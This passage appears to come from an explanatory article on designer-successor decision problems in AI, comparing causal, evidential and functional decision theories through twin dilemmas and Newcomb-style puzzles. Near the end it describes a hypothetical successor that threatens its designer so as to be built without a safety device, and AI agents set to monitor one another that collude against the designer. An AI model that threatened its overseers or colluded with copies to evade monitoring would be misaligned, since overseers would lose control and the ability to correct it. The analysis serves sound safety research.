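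The Löbian obstacle does not directly affect MAIDs, because their agents maximise expected utility and do not need proofs. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It remains a problem for a designer that insists on certainty. A designer that accepts probabilities still needs a sound estimate of what a smarter successor will achieve.

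### When designer and successor reason alike

The test for a Nash equilibrium changes one agent's policy and holds the others fixed. This is questionable if the designer and its successor run the same program. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, study the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that know they have identical source code. They use mechanised graphs, which have extra nodes for the decision rules, to compare three decision theories:

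| Theory | What the agent maximises | Choice against its twin |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D=d),\,obs]$ | defect |
| Evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid D=d,\,obs]$ | cooperate |
| Functional | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\tilde D=\tilde d)]$ | cooperate |

$D$ is the agent's decision, $\tilde D$ is its decision rule, $obs$ is what it has observed, and $do$ marks a value set by intervention. A causal agent considers changing only its own act, with the twin's act held fixed. An evidential agent treats its act as evidence of what the twin will do. A functional agent considers changing the output of the program it shares with the twin, which also changes the twin's act.

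In the earlier signal-code example, both agents get 10 if they both choose the first code, 4 if they both choose the second, and 0 if their codes differ. Suppose the successor makes the same choice as the designer with probability $r$, because they reason alike, and otherwise chooses the second code. An evidential designer expects $10r$ from the first code and 4 from the second, so it chooses the first if $r$ is above 0.4. A causal designer that is sure the successor will use the second code chooses the second too, however alike they are.

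In the main ship example, the two agents face different decisions, so shared code matters less. The successor's decision theory can still matter, because a designer that solves the game is predicting the successor's policy. This resembles the Transparent Newcomb puzzle, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box only if it expects the player, on seeing the money, to leave a thousand dollars in a second box. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes whatever they see, so they rarely find the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, they expect $11,000. An agent that had committed to leaving the thousand would expect about $990,000, and an updateless agent expects the same without a prior commitment.

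An updateless successor could exploit its designer in a similar way. When the menu has only the output-only and penalised designs, the successor could threaten to wait in calm weather and sail in storms if fitted with the device. This threat was empty before, but an updateless successor could carry it out because it would consider the consequences of its whole policy. A designer that predicts the policy leaves the device out, so the successor gets 10 instead of 8.8, and the designer gets 1 instead of the 7.2 calculated by backward induction.

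The designer might prefer a successor that follows causal decision theory and makes no such threats. But Demski and colleagues point out that causal decision theory can recommend switching to another theory when the agent faces problems like Newcomb's, so a successor that can modify itself may not stay causal.

The designer can represent shared reasoning in a diagram by adding the common program as a parent of both decision rules, but must then decide whether a change to one rule comes with a change to the other. To answer this using functional decision theory, the designer needs to know what would happen if the program gave a different output everywhere it runs. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain how to find this out, even in principle. They suggest substituting an updateless form of evidential decision theory, which requires only ordinary probabilities and seems to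 differ from functional decision theory only on problems that some philosophers consider badly defined.

The question also matters for a designer that builds several successors to watch one another. MacDermott and colleagues note that some AI safety proposals rely on such agents not cooperating with each other. Agents that recognise each other as twins may cooperate anyway, against the designer.
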